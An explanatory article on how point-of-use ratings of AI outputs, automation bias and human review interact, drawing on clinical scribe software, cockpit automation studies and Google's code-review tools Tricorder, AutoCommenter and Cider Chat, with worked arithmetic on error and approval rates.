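# Expert review of AI recommendations: ratings at the point of use, automation bias and meaningful human review

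## What a rating records and what a human reviewer adds

In expert review of AI recommendations, software proposes an answer and a qualified person decides what to do with it. Doctors work this way with programs that draft their notes or suggest a diagnosis, programmers with tools that write code, and insurance staff with systems that recommend paying or refusing a claim. Employers and suppliers usually ask the expert to stop wrong recommendations before they do harm, and to report them so that somebody can improve the system.

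A program records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, but leaves out the penicillin allergy the patient mentioned. The doctor now has two jobs. One is to decide on the case, which means adding the allergy before signing the note. The other is to report on the system, which means telling whoever runs the program that it left out an allergy. The supplier may learn nothing from a correction typed into the note, and a complaint to the supplier doesn't correct the note. Both jobs depend on the doctor noticing the omission. Evidence is needed on whether doing them improves the software, the doctor's decisions or the patient's health.

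### The path of a rating

Users usually report on an AI's output through a point-of-use rating, a judgement of one particular output that they give inside the working software, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Commure, a health software company, sells an AI scribe, a program that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note. Commure's user documentation describes much of what happens to a rating, but it is the vendor's account of how the product should work, not a study of how clinicians use it.

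According to Commure's *Rate this Scribe*, the clinician opens a draft note and presses the rating button in a bar at the bottom of the screen, which opens a dialog with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down brings up a list of reasons to tick (missing key information, inaccurate information, formatting or structure, irrelevant content, other) and a comment field of up to 3,000 characters, which the clinician can fill by typing or by voice. The instructions are inconsistent about whether the comment is required, since it is optional in the step-by-step guide but compulsory in the description of the thumbs-down dialog. A compulsory comment gives the engineers more detail to work with, but it also gives a hurried doctor a reason not to press the button.

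The bar also holds a "Submit" button, which sends the finished note to the patient's electronic record. The rating dialog has its own "Submit" button, which sends the rating. Correcting the note is a separate action. In Commure's iPhone and iPad guide, *Note Actions*, the clinician taps a pen icon to edit the text. Commure recommends ratings for "one-off corrections" and gives a missing allergy as an example. That wording is unfortunate because no step in the rating procedure adds the allergy to the note. If a doctor rates the draft down and then submits it unedited, the error enters the patient's record even though the doctor has reported it.

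Commure's *AI User Feedback* describes a dashboard where clinicians and administrators can read submitted ratings. Each entry has a time and a status, "New" or "Viewed", and opens to show the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the comment and the note in question. "Viewed" means only that somebody has seen the feedback, and a reader can mark a whole batch as viewed at once. Commure says its own team also reviews all feedback to improve notes across the platform. The document lists no field for the version of the model that wrote the note, the rater's role, the cause of the fault, the repair, or a later check that the repair worked, though Commure may well keep such records in-house.

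The missing fields are the ones an engineer would need. An allergy can vanish from a note because the microphone missed it, the transcription garbled it, the model dropped it while summarising, or the template has no place for it. Each fault has a different remedy, but a thumbs-down looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to check the recording and the transcript. They also need the model version, since an update may already have removed the fault, and the rater's role, since a surgeon and a billing specialist may want different things from the same note. After the repair, somebody has to run the new version on the original recording and many others to check that the allergy is back and nothing else has broken.

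US regulators have set a minimum record for feedback on one class of medical software. *Decision support interventions* (2024), the federal guide to certifying health record systems for this function, covers "evidence-based" prompts, such as an alert drawn from a clinical guideline. Users must be able to give electronic feedback on a prompt, and designated staff must be able to export that feedback with the prompt, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. Recording the action is a good idea because the meaning of a complaint about an alert depends on whether the doctor followed or overrode it. The feedback requirement does not apply to predictive tools, a separate category in the rule for software built on training data.

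National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that a later final rule, published on October 28, 2026, and effective on December 28, removes the earlier rule's requirements on "source attributes" (who developed a tool, from what evidence or data, and when they last revised it) and on risk management. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) does not list the feedback clause among the cuts to decision support, so the clause probably still applies.

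Suki, which also makes note-writing software, handles the details differently. Its *Give Feedback on a Clinical Note* (2026) tells developers to offer a score from 1 to 5, accept one submission per session, never let the rating hold up approving or saving the note, and avoid pestering clinicians who skip the question. The sample code sends the score with identifiers for the session and the clinician. These rules are sensible in a clinic, but they let most people skip the rating. The response rate, meaning the share of outputs shown that receive a rating, can be tiny. Google's coding assistant collected ratings on fewer than one answer in a hundred. If the rated outputs were a random sample, having few of them would only make the estimate noisy. The larger danger is selective non-response, where rated outputs differ systematically from unrated ones, for instance because only annoyed users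 bother to respond.

Suki treats a rating as a sign of whether the note was ready to use or needed heavy editing. The edits would show that more directly. A rating is explicit feedback, which the user gives deliberately, while edits are implicit feedback, which comes from the user's behaviour. Implicit feedback arrives with every note and takes no extra effort from the doctor, but it's ambiguous where clarity would help most, because an unedited note may be perfect or the doctor may not have read it.

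Even a well-documented complaint may not reach anyone who will act on it. PowerScribe One, a program for radiology reports, collects diagnostic logs with a problem report by default, but Microsoft's *In-app user feedback* warns that the report does not open a support case, so the hospital has to open one separately. Someone has to deliberately set up a process for answering and acting on comments, as the two organisations in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* did alongside their feedback links.

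### Errors that the expert does not notice

In the example so far, the doctor has spotted the missing allergy, but psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits found reasons not to count on that. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Their paper, *Automation bias*, describes the pilots' use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the automation's errors.

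*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Mosier, defines two forms of automation bias. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid without verifying it, or despite contrary information from other sources. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. A doctor makes an error of commission by signing an AI-drafted note that lists an allergy the patient does not have, and an error of omission by signing one that leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy.

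In Skitka's experiment, 80 undergraduates used a simulated flight display. While using a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, they watched gauges and a map and pressed the right button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press, and the others had no aid. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

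People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for people who had watched the gauges themselves. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the same screen showed the correct reading, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors, because they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. This is a problem for any workplace whose main safeguard is a notice that the AI can make mistakes.

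These participants were students doing a joystick task, not experts doing their own work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments up to that date and concluded that complacency, which means paying less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Later experiments tested this by giving physicians and radiologists wrong AI advice on their own cases.

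People can rely on automation too much or neglect it, which Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse" and "disuse". Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research had found both to be common. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In expert review, over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a right one.

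False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the target event is. Suppose a dangerous drug interaction occurs in one prescription in a thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of those cases but also goes off for 5% of the rest. Only about one alarm in fifty is then genuine. When doctors learn from experience to dismiss such alarms, hospitals call it alert fatigue.

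### What review does to the error rate

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and an expert can either accept it or decide to depart from it, which is called an override. This gives four possible outcomes. This table shows the counts for an invented system that handles 10,000 cases and is wrong in 5% of them, with a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and overrides 3% of its correct advice.

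| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct result: 9,215 | Under-reliance, a wrongful override: 285 |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, the error goes through: 200 | Caught error: 300 |

If every caught error ends in a correct result, and every wrongful override ends in an error, then

final error rate = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − AI error rate) × wrongful override rate

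With these numbers, the error rate after review is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0485, or 4.85%. Over 10,000 recommendations, review reduces the number of errors from 500 to 485. The organisation has paid for 10,000 reviews to get 15 fewer errors, even though the reviewer catches most of the system's mistakes and very rarely rejects good advice.

The reason is that at a 5% AI error rate, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the wrongful override rate applies to far more cases than the catch rate does. Review lowers the total number of errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the wrongful override rate. If the same reviewer checks a system that errs in 20% of cases, the final error rate drops to 10.4%, about half the system's own rate. With a system that errs in 1% of cases, review raises the error rate to about 3.4%, more than three times what it would be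 without review.

Skitka's figures allow a test of this with real people. A machine that followed every instruction from the aid, and otherwise did nothing, would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. People working with the aid averaged 88.67. They correctly handled 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but mishandled about 5 of the 88 on which it was right (probably more often through lapses than deliberate overrides). People without the aid averaged 83.68. People with the aid therefore scored about five points higher than people without it, but less than one point higher than the machine would have.

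The formula is rough. A doctor can notice that a diagnosis is wrong and replace it with another wrong one, and a programmer can reject good code for other code that works just as well. The formula also counts all errors alike. If the 300 caught errors are missing allergies and the 285 new ones are clumsy phrases, the review was well worth doing. The catch rate also depends on more than the reviewer. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's own reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Laws that require meaningful human review, meaning review by a person who has and uses the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, are in effect meant to raise that rate.

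An organisation can't calculate the catch rate from its own records, because unnoticed errors look the same there as correct results. To measure it, someone has to independently re-check a sample or plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Ratings can't replace these checks. In the table, the expert rejects 585 recommendations, of which 285 were right. If experts give a thumbs-down to the same share of the right and wrong recommendations they reject, almost half of the complaints will be about correct advice, and none will be about the 200 errors they missed.

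### What "quality improved" can mean

A supplier that announces better quality after collecting feedback may have any of four results in mind, and they can move separately.

The approval ratio, positive ratings divided by all ratings, is the easiest measure to collect. It can rise while the software stays the same. Suppose clinicians rate 20 notes, 14 up and 6 down, for an approval ratio of 70%. If four of the dissatisfied clinicians then stop rating, notes of the same quality get 14 positive ratings out of 16, or 87.5%.

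The claim that more outputs are correct is stronger and needs an independent check, such as having people compare a sample of notes with the recordings. That check doesn't measure how well the expert and the system decide together. Suppose the invented system's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, and its reviewer, reassured, catches 45% of the errors instead of 60%. If the reviewer still wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs, the final error rate rises from 4.85% to 5.08%. To show that joint decisions have improved, somebody has to score the final decisions separately and compare them with what the expert alone and the software alone would have decided.

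Correcting an error may not improve the patient's outcome. A corrected allergy record protects the patient only if a later prescriber reads it, and a correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows. Outcomes also depend on many things that neither the doctor nor the software controls, so a study usually needs many patients and a comparison group to detect a change.

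## Google's code review: ratings that led to fixes

In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's change before it joins the company's shared code and comments on the lines that need work. The programmer revises the change until the reviewer approves it. At Google, software also comments on the changes, and both the programmer and the reviewer can rate its comments with a click. Google's engineers have published a good deal about how they used these ratings, so outsiders can trace some complaints to the fixes that followed.

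### Tricorder and the "Not useful" button

Tricorder is Google's platform for automated code checks. It runs programs called analyzers on each proposed change, and each looks for particular kinds of fault, such as unused variables or documentation errors. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues reported in *Tricorder* (2015) that about 30 analyzers were producing some 93,000 findings a day. The findings appear in the code review tool as comments next to the relevant lines.

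Each comment has a "Not useful" button. The reviewer also has a "Please fix" button, which tells the author to deal with the problem, and if the analyzer proposes a correction, the author can accept it with "Apply fix". For each analyzer, Tricorder's team calculates

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

This is the approval ratio turned upside down, with two of the three buttons counting as approval.

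The team also changed what counts as an error. A false positive is normally a warning about a fault that isn't there, but the team counted "effective false positives", which are warnings on which the developer takes no positive action, whatever the reason. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) explains that this includes correct warnings the developer doesn't understand and ignores, but excludes mistaken warnings if the developer changes the code anyway to make it easier to read.

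This definition is sensible for deciding whether a tool is worth developers' time, but it is a poor measure of whether the tool is right. When a developer wrongly dismisses a real bug, the dismissal counts as the analyzer's error, so the developer's under-reliance on the tool looks like a fault in the software.

In one case at Google, ratings that were mistaken about the code still led to a useful fix. In 2014 a team released a check on a function that fills placeholders in text. The function accepted only one type of placeholder, `%s`, and the check warned programmers when they passed the function more arguments than it could use. About once a week somebody pressed "Not useful" and complained that the warning was wrong because the number of placeholders matched the number of arguments. The warning was correct every time, because the programmers were using placeholders that the function didn't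 support. The team rewrote the message to say that only `%s` works, and the complaints stopped.

Tricorder's rules make a particular team responsible for such repairs. Outside teams wrote most of the analyzers (125 of 146 by January 2018) and receive the bug reports that follow from "Not useful" clicks, with the details of the comment already filled in. According to the 2015 paper, an analyzer with a not-useful rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its writer must show progress. Above 25%, Tricorder's team may switch it off immediately. The 2018 article describes a stricter rule, under which Tricorder's team disables any analyzer above 10% until its writers improve it. Sadowski chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", according to a footnote, but having a known limit seems to matter more than its exact value. Commure's dashboard for AI-drafted medical notes can show that somebody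 has viewed a complaint, while at Google a named team has to act on complaints or risk losing its analyzer.

The click counts can also reveal new bugs in an analyzer. DocComments, which checks documentation in Java code, began 2014 on probation, and its developer worked to bring its "Not useful" rate below 10%. In week 24 a new bug was introduced, and "Not useful" clicks rose sharply. The developer traced the bug through the reports and click logs and released a fix nine weeks later. A sudden jump like this is easier to interpret than the level of the rate, because the developers using the analyzer and their clicking habits had probably not changed at the same moment.

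In a book chapter on these tools, Google recounts that its code review tool used to let each programmer hide the results of chosen analyzers. When the company removed the setting, programmers complained at once, and their complaints exposed real faults. For example, a style checker for C++ had been running on files in another language, Objective-C, and producing nonsense. The affected programmers had hidden its results, so the people who could have fixed it didn't hear about the problem.

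### Warnings that nobody clicks on

On an average day in the 2015 data, reviewers clicked "Please fix" on 716 findings, and 48 findings got a "Not useful" click. Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* that people responded to 0.8% of findings. The rate for warnings people actually saw was probably higher, because most findings were on lines the code's author hadn't changed, and the tool hides those by default. Google couldn't count how many results anyone looked at.

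The 2015 paper gives several reasons why clicks are an imperfect measure. Developers often fix a problem before the reviewer sees it, or fix it in their own editor instead of pressing "Apply fix", and the rate includes neither repair. They may also ignore a bad warning instead of rating it down, or click by accident. The paper reasonably calls clicks a good signal for "developer annoyance".

Google's chapter puts the overall effective false-positive rate at just below 5%. The not-useful rate in the 2015 paper was typically around 5%, so the chapter is probably using the same click-based measure. If so, there is a large omission, because a rate calculated only from clicks leaves out ignored warnings, which are effective false positives by definition.

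Ljungberg and colleagues built a similar system at another company, with more than 3,000 employees, and ran it for eight weeks. It posted 20,834 comments, and its maintainers switched off 16 categories of warning because of "Not useful" clicks. Only 52 people made those clicks. According to a chart of clicks per person, two of them made 118 and 162 of the 571 clicks, about half the total, so a couple of programmers can evidently decide which warnings everyone else sees.

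Going by clicks alone, the maintainers would have missed both useful and useless warnings. Nobody marked any of the 2,273 comments from one analyzer, Flake8, as not useful or resolved, but changes in the code suggest that developers acted on 163 of them. In a small follow-up survey, one developer disagreed with 32 of the 34 comments on a change but had never pressed "Not useful".

### AutoCommenter

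Tricorder's early analyzers mostly applied rules that programmers had written by hand. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a Google system that learned its rules from examples. Its language model predicts where a file breaks the company's written guidelines on style and good practice, and which guideline it breaks. The system then posts a comment with a short summary and a link. The model's training data included about 800,000 examples from code reviews in which human reviewers had linked to a guideline.

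About 3,000 volunteers began using it in July 2022. Google gave it to roughly half of its developers in July 2023, as part of an experiment, and to all of them that October. Authors and reviewers could give a comment a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and reviewers could also press "Please fix". The team measured

useful ratio = comments with a thumbs-up or "Please fix" ÷ all comments with feedback

Written reports from users revealed the first serious fault. Within days of the launch to volunteers, users filed a large number of issues, many about a single guideline on importing code in Python. Python 3.9 had changed where programmers should import certain type names from, and Google had updated its guideline in early 2022. The model had learned from older reviews, so it kept enforcing the old rule. Retraining it on corrected data would have taken a long time, so the engineers added a filter that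 blocked the outdated comments when the code matched certain patterns. The written reports showed which guideline was out of date, while a thumbs-down would have shown only that people disliked the comments.

After several months, the useful ratio was stuck at around 54%, and the team wanted 80% before a wider release. In April 2023 they recruited 15 developers from partner teams to judge about 370 comments that users had already rated. The developers didn't see the original ratings, but looked at the linked guideline and the surrounding code to judge whether each comment was correct and whether they would bother to act on it. They found 60% of the comments useful.

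The raters' explanations were more useful than their percentage, because the bad comments fell into patterns. Some comments linked to a full page of dense text, and the code's author couldn't tell which part applied. Others were correct but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop at the end of a code comment. In other cases, the model had learned a guideline too broadly. For example, it learned to prefer one C++ function over another where both do the same job, then recommended the preferred function where only the other would work.

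The engineers identified 17 guideline links that produced comments nobody could usefully act on, and stopped AutoCommenter from posting them. They then recalculated the earlier ratings without those comments:

| Comments counted | Useful according to developers' ratings | Useful according to independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 60% |
| Without the 17 links | 66% | 74% |

They then suppressed five similar links that the raters hadn't judged and rewrote the summaries for all the frequently used guidelines. With these changes, AutoCommenter reached the 80% target. At Google, people decided what to fix at each step, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users to train the model itself.

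### How much better AutoCommenter became

The rise from 54% to 66% is weak evidence of improvement. The engineers looked for links with bad comments, removed them, and recalculated the ratio on the same ratings, which was bound to raise it. The calculation is useful for showing how much of the dissatisfaction came from those 17 links, but the remaining comments were exactly the same as before.

The later 80% is better evidence, as it appears to come from new ratings after the changes. Developers probably saw a smaller share of irritating comments. The paper reports the effects of the suppression and the new summaries together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the gain. The tool was also moving from volunteers to a much larger group of developers, who may rate differently.

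The independent raters don't resolve this either, because they saw only comments that had already received a click. Their 60% can't be extended to the large majority that received none. Adding a few hundred unrated comments to the sample would have been an easy way to check for selective non-response. The paper also doesn't report how often raters and developers agreed about individual comments, and the similar totals of 54% and 60% don't show that they did.

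A bigger problem is that suppression raises the ratio by making AutoCommenter post fewer comments. If 54 of 100 rated comments are useful, removing 18 unhelpful ones leaves 54 useful comments out of 82, or 66%. Removing 20 unhelpful ones and 4 useful ones leaves 50 out of 76, which is also 66%, but AutoCommenter no longer reports four problems that developers wanted to hear about. Vijayvergiya and colleagues say that suppression worked "without major sacrifices in efficacy", but they don't report how many useful comments it removed.

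Developers can't rate a comment that never appears, so their ratings couldn't reveal correct comments that AutoCommenter had held back. The team had learned this earlier, when they set AutoCommenter to post only predictions in which the model's confidence was at least 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then read several hundred of the predictions this rule had held back, and around 80% were correct.

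According to the paper, the 85 links the tool uses most account for 90% of its comments but cover only 35% of the past human comments that cite a guideline. The team openly preferred few, reliable comments to complete coverage. More recent tools also have trouble with coverage. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, incompleteness was the most frequent problem with AI review comments, and 54% of respondents met it at least half the time. A quarter reported feeding human feedback from reviews back into the AI's instructions, and 11% had scaled AI review back after negative feedback.

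Whether suppressing a comment does harm depends on the human reviewer. A colleague at Google still reads every change and may catch the problem. But Google built AutoCommenter to relieve reviewers of checking guidelines, so that they could concentrate on what the code does. A reviewer who relies on it may stop looking for the problems it no longer flags, as Skitka's participants did when their automated aid failed to report an event. The paper doesn't measure whether this happened.

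Google also tested the tool as a whole in an experiment that randomly assigned AutoCommenter to about half of its developers. The team found no statistically significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments and replies they needed. Coding speed improved slightly, and the team guessed that developers were spending less time switching to the documentation.

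The team concluded that the tool had no adverse effects and released it to everyone. That was a reasonable decision about workflow, but the experiment leaves most of the improvement claim untested. It compared having AutoCommenter with not having it, so it couldn't show what the ratings and repairs had contributed. Testing that would have required giving some developers the old version and others the new one. The reported outcomes also don't include bugs or how well the finished code followed the guidelines. The tool was meant to save reviewers' time, but the experiment found no measurable saving, even with the useful ratio at its target.

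### From ratings to fixes

Even after the wide release, developers rated only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and 2% of its warnings in the code editor. That is still a better response than Google's coding assistant got. Developers seemed to read more than they rated, since they hovered over about half of the editor warnings, which brings up the full text.

Vijayvergiya and colleagues therefore compared 6,000 pairs of file versions, one from when AutoCommenter posted a comment and one from when the author merged the change. In 50% of the pairs, the model no longer raised the comment on the final version. An unrelated edit could have made the comment disappear, so the team inspected 40 of those cases by hand and found that the author had fixed the problem described in 80% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives an estimate that developers resolve about 40% of comments.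 Because the team checked only 40 cases by hand, the true figure could plausibly be between about 33% and 45%.

Ratings therefore miss most of the comments that developers act on and most of those they ignore. If developers resolved 40% of comments and rated 10%, then at least half of all comments got neither a fix nor a rating. By Tricorder's definition, nearly all of the unresolved 60% would be effective false positives, even though the system's useful ratio was 80% and the platform's limit on effective false positives was 10%. The comparison is a bit harsh, because a developer may fix something in a later change or learn from a comment without acting on it. But it shows how much the useful ratio can overstate a system's usefulness when it leaves out developers who neither rate a comment nor act on it.

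A fix rate, the share of recommendations that lead to a repair, avoids this problem because it doesn't need anybody to click. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues describe its weaknesses in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, using data from Amazon's code review tool. One weakness is that problems that are easy to fix get higher rates. A developer can quickly remove a password written into the code, but replacing a weak encryption method may take weeks because other programs expect the old one. The encryption warning therefore gets a low fix rate, even though it may matter just as much.

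The other weakness of a fix rate is that it can fall when a tool succeeds in teaching people. One Amazon rule warned developers who opened a stream of files and forgot to close it. Of the 246 developers who received the warning, 142 (58%) fixed the problem in the same review. Later, 62 of the 246 submitted another change involving the same kind of code, and 48 of them wrote it correctly without a warning. The other 14 needed a second warning, and only 4 of them (29%) fixed the problem. The rule's fix rate had halved, even though most of the developers who wrote this kind of code again no longer needed the warning.

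Luo and colleagues suggest also counting these "true negatives", meaning code that the rule applies to and that already follows it. Ratings are affected in the same way as fixes, because developers who have learned the rule get no more warnings to rate, so the feedback comes from people who disagree or don't care. The argument is convincing, but the data are limited. The study covers five rules, and Luo and colleagues say they did not intend any of the results to be statistically significant. It also has no comparison group, so some of those 48 developers may have known the rule all along and broken it once by mistake.

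Fix rates for newer AI reviewers vary widely. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 AI review tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. For the four tools with enough data, between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments led to a code change that addressed at least one of their points, compared with 60% for human reviewers in the same projects over the same periods. The researchers used language models to judge whether a change had addressed a comment, and the models' judgements matched human ones about 91% of the time in a test on 150 comments.

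For the most widely used tool, 40% of the AI comments contained no suggestion or only a vague one. Tools that commented on specific blocks of code did better than those that commented on a whole file. The tools ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the low figures don't show how well current systems perform.

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 54,713 comments by three newer AI agents, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, and found that about 71% were resolved and 15,652 were not. They counted a comment as resolved when somebody marked its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub, which a developer can do after fixing the code or just to clear a useless comment off the page. The agents may well be better than the older tools, but the gap between 71% and 19% can't show by how much, because the two studies count different things. Developers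 rarely explained why they left a comment unresolved, and only 1,056 of the unresolved comments received any reply. In a sample of those discussions, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, shows why changing the line a reviewer flagged may not fix the problem. In the paper's example, a reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3, when it should reject everything below one. The programmer reformats the line, and the review platform marks the comment as outdated, though the function behaves as before. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version is correct, but then an edit elsewhere makes the function accept zero again.

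Alenezi tested this on artificial code histories containing 441 such concerns. A simple rule that treated a comment as settled once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. Alenezi built the histories to include partial repairs and relapses, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real projects. It is still a good reason to read the code, as Google's team did with their 40 cases, or better, to run a test that fails while the problem remains.

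Developers can also accept a suggestion that makes the code worse. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared suggestions from AI agents with those from human reviewers. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions, significantly less than the share of human suggestions they adopted. The adopted AI suggestions also came with larger increases in code size and complexity. Some of that extra code may be worthwhile, such as a check for a case the author forgot, but a fix rate counts an adopted suggestion as a success whether or not the added code was needed.

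## Google's coding assistant: ratings on fewer than one answer in a hundred

Cider Chat is the AI assistant in Cider, the program Google's developers use to write code. Developers type questions and requests, such as asking what an error message means, and can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 professional developers, who sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. The developers rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. Only 2% of the conversations contained a rating.

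Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate, far below AutoCommenter's 10%, to developers having little reason to interrupt their work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports similar behavior among clinicians in a hospital pilot, who wrote detailed explanations when they rated an answer negatively but gave no feedback when it was good enough.

Response rates can be far higher. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology, users rated 42.5% of 6,291 answers and liked 92.9% of those. They left the other 3,620 unrated, so approval across all the answers could be anywhere from 39%, if users would have disliked every unrated answer, to 97%, if they would have liked them all. For Cider Chat, the same calculation gives a range of almost 0 to 100%.

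### Reading the developer's next message

Nam and colleagues instead used implicit feedback, looking for satisfaction or irritation in the developer's next message. A language model scored each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers treated the score as a judgment of the previous answer. They left out the first message of each conversation, which isn't a reply to anything, so 83% of messages got a score. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as complaints, so the researchers had a model separate the error log from the developer's own words and scored only the developer's words.

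About 7% of all messages were classified as negative and 1% as positive, so roughly 8% of turns provided a signal, more than 13 times the share with a rating.

To check the scores, two of the researchers labelled 50 messages from each category by hand. The automatic label matched theirs in 75% of cases (85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive). The mismatches among neutral messages matter especially because the model labelled most messages neutral. If a quarter of those messages did express satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model missed about 6,700, more than twice as many as it labelled positive or negative. This is a rough estimate from 50 messages, but it suggests that the method is better for finding examples of satisfaction and dissatisfaction than for measuring how common they are.

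The researchers could compare the sentiment scores with the button ratings on only 32 turns, where the developer had pressed a button and the message wasn't neutral. The scores and ratings were significantly associated, but the sample is too small to show how often they agree. Developers with a more positive average score in one four-week period were also slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four weeks. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. The sample also excludes anyone who made ten or fewer requests, which leaves out most of the people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

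Nam and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment reflects the developer's opinion of an answer, and that this opinion may be mistaken. A developer who believes a subtly incorrect answer may well type "thanks". The study's hand labels don't help with this, because they also recorded satisfaction, not correctness.

### How selective non-response distorts the approval ratio

An invented example shows how far ratings can diverge from accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 10% are wrong. Users notice half of the errors and give a thumbs-down to 4% of those they notice. They give a thumbs-up to 0.4% of all the other answers, including the errors they missed. Then suppose the errors become more plausible, so users notice only a quarter of them.

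| | Users notice half the errors | Users notice a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors noticed | 500 | 250 |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 10 |
| Thumbs-up | 38 | 39 |
| Approval ratio | 66% | 80% |

The approval ratio rises by 14 points although the assistant is as accurate as before, and its users are worse off because they now act on 750 errors instead of 500. The new ratio is closer to the true accuracy of 90% only by luck, because unnoticed errors raise it while annoyed users, who are more likely to respond, lower it.

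In symbols, let *e* be the error rate, *n* the share of errors that users notice, *d* the share of noticed errors they rate down and *u* the share of other answers they rate up. Then

approval ratio = *u*(1 − *en*) ÷ [*u*(1 − *en*) + *d* × *en*]

Errors affect the ratings only when users notice them. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, with users who notice every error, would therefore get the same 20 thumbs-downs and 38 thumbs-ups as one that is wrong 20% of the time, with users who notice a quarter of the errors, because in both cases users notice errors in 5% of answers.

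Comparing groups of users is just as risky. If surgeons rate down 8% of the errors they notice and physicians rate down 4%, and the groups are otherwise identical, the surgeons' approval ratio is 49% and the physicians' is 66%. A manager might conclude that the software doesn't suit surgery, when the gap exists only because surgeons are more likely to rate down the errors they notice.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows that the ratio is misleading even if users never misjudge an answer. For each topic, an operator can see how many answers got a rating and how many of those ratings were positive. The operator doesn't know the share of good answers, how often satisfied users leave a rating or how often dissatisfied users do. With two observed numbers and three unknown ones, many error rates fit the same data.

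The test used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored for quality, about 62% of which counted as good. In the main simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, and the plain approval ratio was 26%. Adding assumptions about how often each kind of user typically responds raised the estimate to 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%.

That is a large improvement, but the test conditions favoured the method. Its assumed response rate for satisfied users centred on 7%, the average rate in the simulation. A real operator can't look this rate up, because a dashboard shows thumbs-ups as a share of all answers, not just good ones. The simulated ratings were also always correct, so the method doesn't correct for errors that users don't notice.

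### Finding faults and sudden changes

Ratings don't have to be representative to help an engineer find a fault. One thumbs-down with a clear explanation may be enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts its engineers' access to conversations for privacy, particularly when the user hasn't reported a problem (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). A report can therefore give an engineer an example that would otherwise be hard to obtain.

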